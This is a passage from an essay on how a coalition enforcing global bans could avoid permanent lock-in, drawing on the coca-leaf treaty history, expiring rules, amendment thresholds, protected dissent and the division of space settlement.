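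Still, drug control is far from lock-in. Bolivia got its exemption, and other countries tolerate traditional use under national law. Colson suspects that both supporters and critics have exaggerated how far the conventions spread a single policy. *The modernisation of treaty regimes* (2018) considers drug control out of step with environmental treaties, which show that an international regime can adapt more easily. The coca ban has survived partly because of its particular procedures, and a coalition could choose better ones, though violators can take advantage of procedures too.

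### Rules that expire

A coalition could give its rules an expiry date. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes something similar for decisions about advanced AI. The leading country might pause development for one month and extend the pause if its leaders needed more time to think. A global convention might adopt a constitution for one year, then renegotiate it. Each decision would draw on what people had learned since the last one.

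The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if members can't agree on a renewal. If the rule lapses, a violator can prepare in secret and wait for that date, or demand payment for its vote. The date has little effect if the rule continues by default. One commenter also objected that MacAskill's series of longer and longer constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. Repeatedly renewing a rule without serious debate is almost the same as making it permanent.

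Expiry is most dangerous for bans on acts that nobody can undo. If a ban on creating locusts lapsed for even a week, someone could launch them then. A safer arrangement would keep the ban in place but make the enforcers' powers expire, so that they regularly have to justify their budgets, searches and secret files. Violators could still hope for a period of weak enforcement between renewals, but their acts would remain illegal.

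### Who can amend or leave

Making a rule easy to amend helps violators bribe or threaten enough members to weaken it, but making it hard to amend lets a few members preserve a mistake. If changing a rule takes 90 votes in a coalition of 100 members, eleven members who profit from the rule can block any reform. If it takes only 51, violators with 45 votes need to win over just six more members. In a world where people can copy or design minds, a faction might create new voters, so an amendment procedure would also need rules about who gets a vote.

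Bolivia's exit and return exempted one country without weakening the rule elsewhere. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, warned that this "would undermine the integrity" of the system, according to UNGASS on Drugs' *Bolivia wins a rightful victory on the coca leaf*. Most of the countries that objected were worried about the procedure, not about chewing coca. Their worry was reasonable, because any country could use the same route to exempt itself from a rule it found inconvenient. If the exempted act gives a competitive advantage, other members soon need the exemption too. A coalition could allow exemptions for acts that hardly affect competitors, such as chewing coca at home, but not for selling stolen horses.

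### Letting people disagree

Violators gain less from protected dissent, because people who argue publicly that a ban is wrong haven't broken it, and enforcers can still stop anyone who breaks it. Free argument carries some risk, since persuasive people can recruit others to a bad cause, and Carlsmith suggests some values may be easier to spread than others. But without it, a mistake in the rules may go unnoticed. MacAskill thinks a dictator would be less likely to make moral progress, partly because dictators never have to listen to opposing views.

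People also need evidence to argue about a constraint, and perfect enforcement can destroy that evidence. If governments had ended coca chewing within 25 years, as the convention required, the World Health Organization would have had no practice left to study. Because people kept chewing, it was possible to find out that the original fear was exaggerated. A coalition could permit small, supervised exceptions to gather such evidence when the forbidden act does limited and reversible damage, but not for acts like murder.

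### Keeping the list short

A short list of forbidden acts leaves more room for different values, but it encourages violators to look for something just outside it. Drug makers do this by inventing new chemicals. In March 2026, the commission that left the coca leaf on its list also added three substances, two of them potent synthetic opioids. The 1961 convention allows such additions without a formal amendment, which helps regulators keep up with evasion. The same procedure can be used to remove a substance, but removing one may face more political resistance than adding a deadly opioid.

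A coalition could instead forbid a kind of harm, such as "killing people without their consent", so that the rule also covers new weapons. This gives enforcers more discretion, and they might interpret "killing" to include deleting a copy of a mind or refusing to create one. Courts independent of the enforcers could limit this. But even a very short list of bans may require inspectors to look everywhere. A coalition that bans only locusts still has to examine every new mind, and its inspectors learn a great deal about everyone else.

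### Stagnation and its alternative

Even a coalition that enforces an excellent rule may do harm by making the world less inventive. Carlsmith fears "stagnation, incompetence, stasis, homogeneity" and compares the danger to guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out. He also points out that people who want more control usually picture their favorite version of it and then get a worse one.

Hanson doubts that the values a coalition would protect are stable. He thinks modern culture faces so little selection pressure that its norms drift in harmful directions, and that a world government enforcing those norms would worsen the damage. In his view, a value like open inquiry will survive only as part of a way of life that can compete. This is a good reason not to protect every custom people like. It is a weaker argument against banning slavery, because slaves suffer whether or not the society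 that keeps them is competitive.

Leaving competition alone doesn't necessarily prevent lock-in, though. If the fastest-growing agents take over and all of them care only about growth, powerful actors again hold values from a much smaller set, which is how Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in. They also count the case in which independent groups settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible, even though nobody would have chosen that outcome.

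MacAskill describes how the first division of space could become permanent if defense is much easier than attack. If groups may keep whatever star systems they reach first, the most powerful groups when settlement begins could hold nearly everything indefinitely. Auctioning the star systems instead would favor whoever was richest at the time. Settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up technology, because by his estimate, minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in our galaxy and to other galaxies.

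Some kind of lock-in may also be hard to avoid in the long run. If civilization has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of settling into a state it never leaves, the chance that it has done so is about 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99 percent after 5,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent. For example, a coalition could delay distant settlement while people decide how to divide space fairly. It could end the delay later, but nobody could call back ships that had left at nearly the speed of light. However, the delay avoids lock-in only if its enforcers are willing to end it, and they would control every ship until then.
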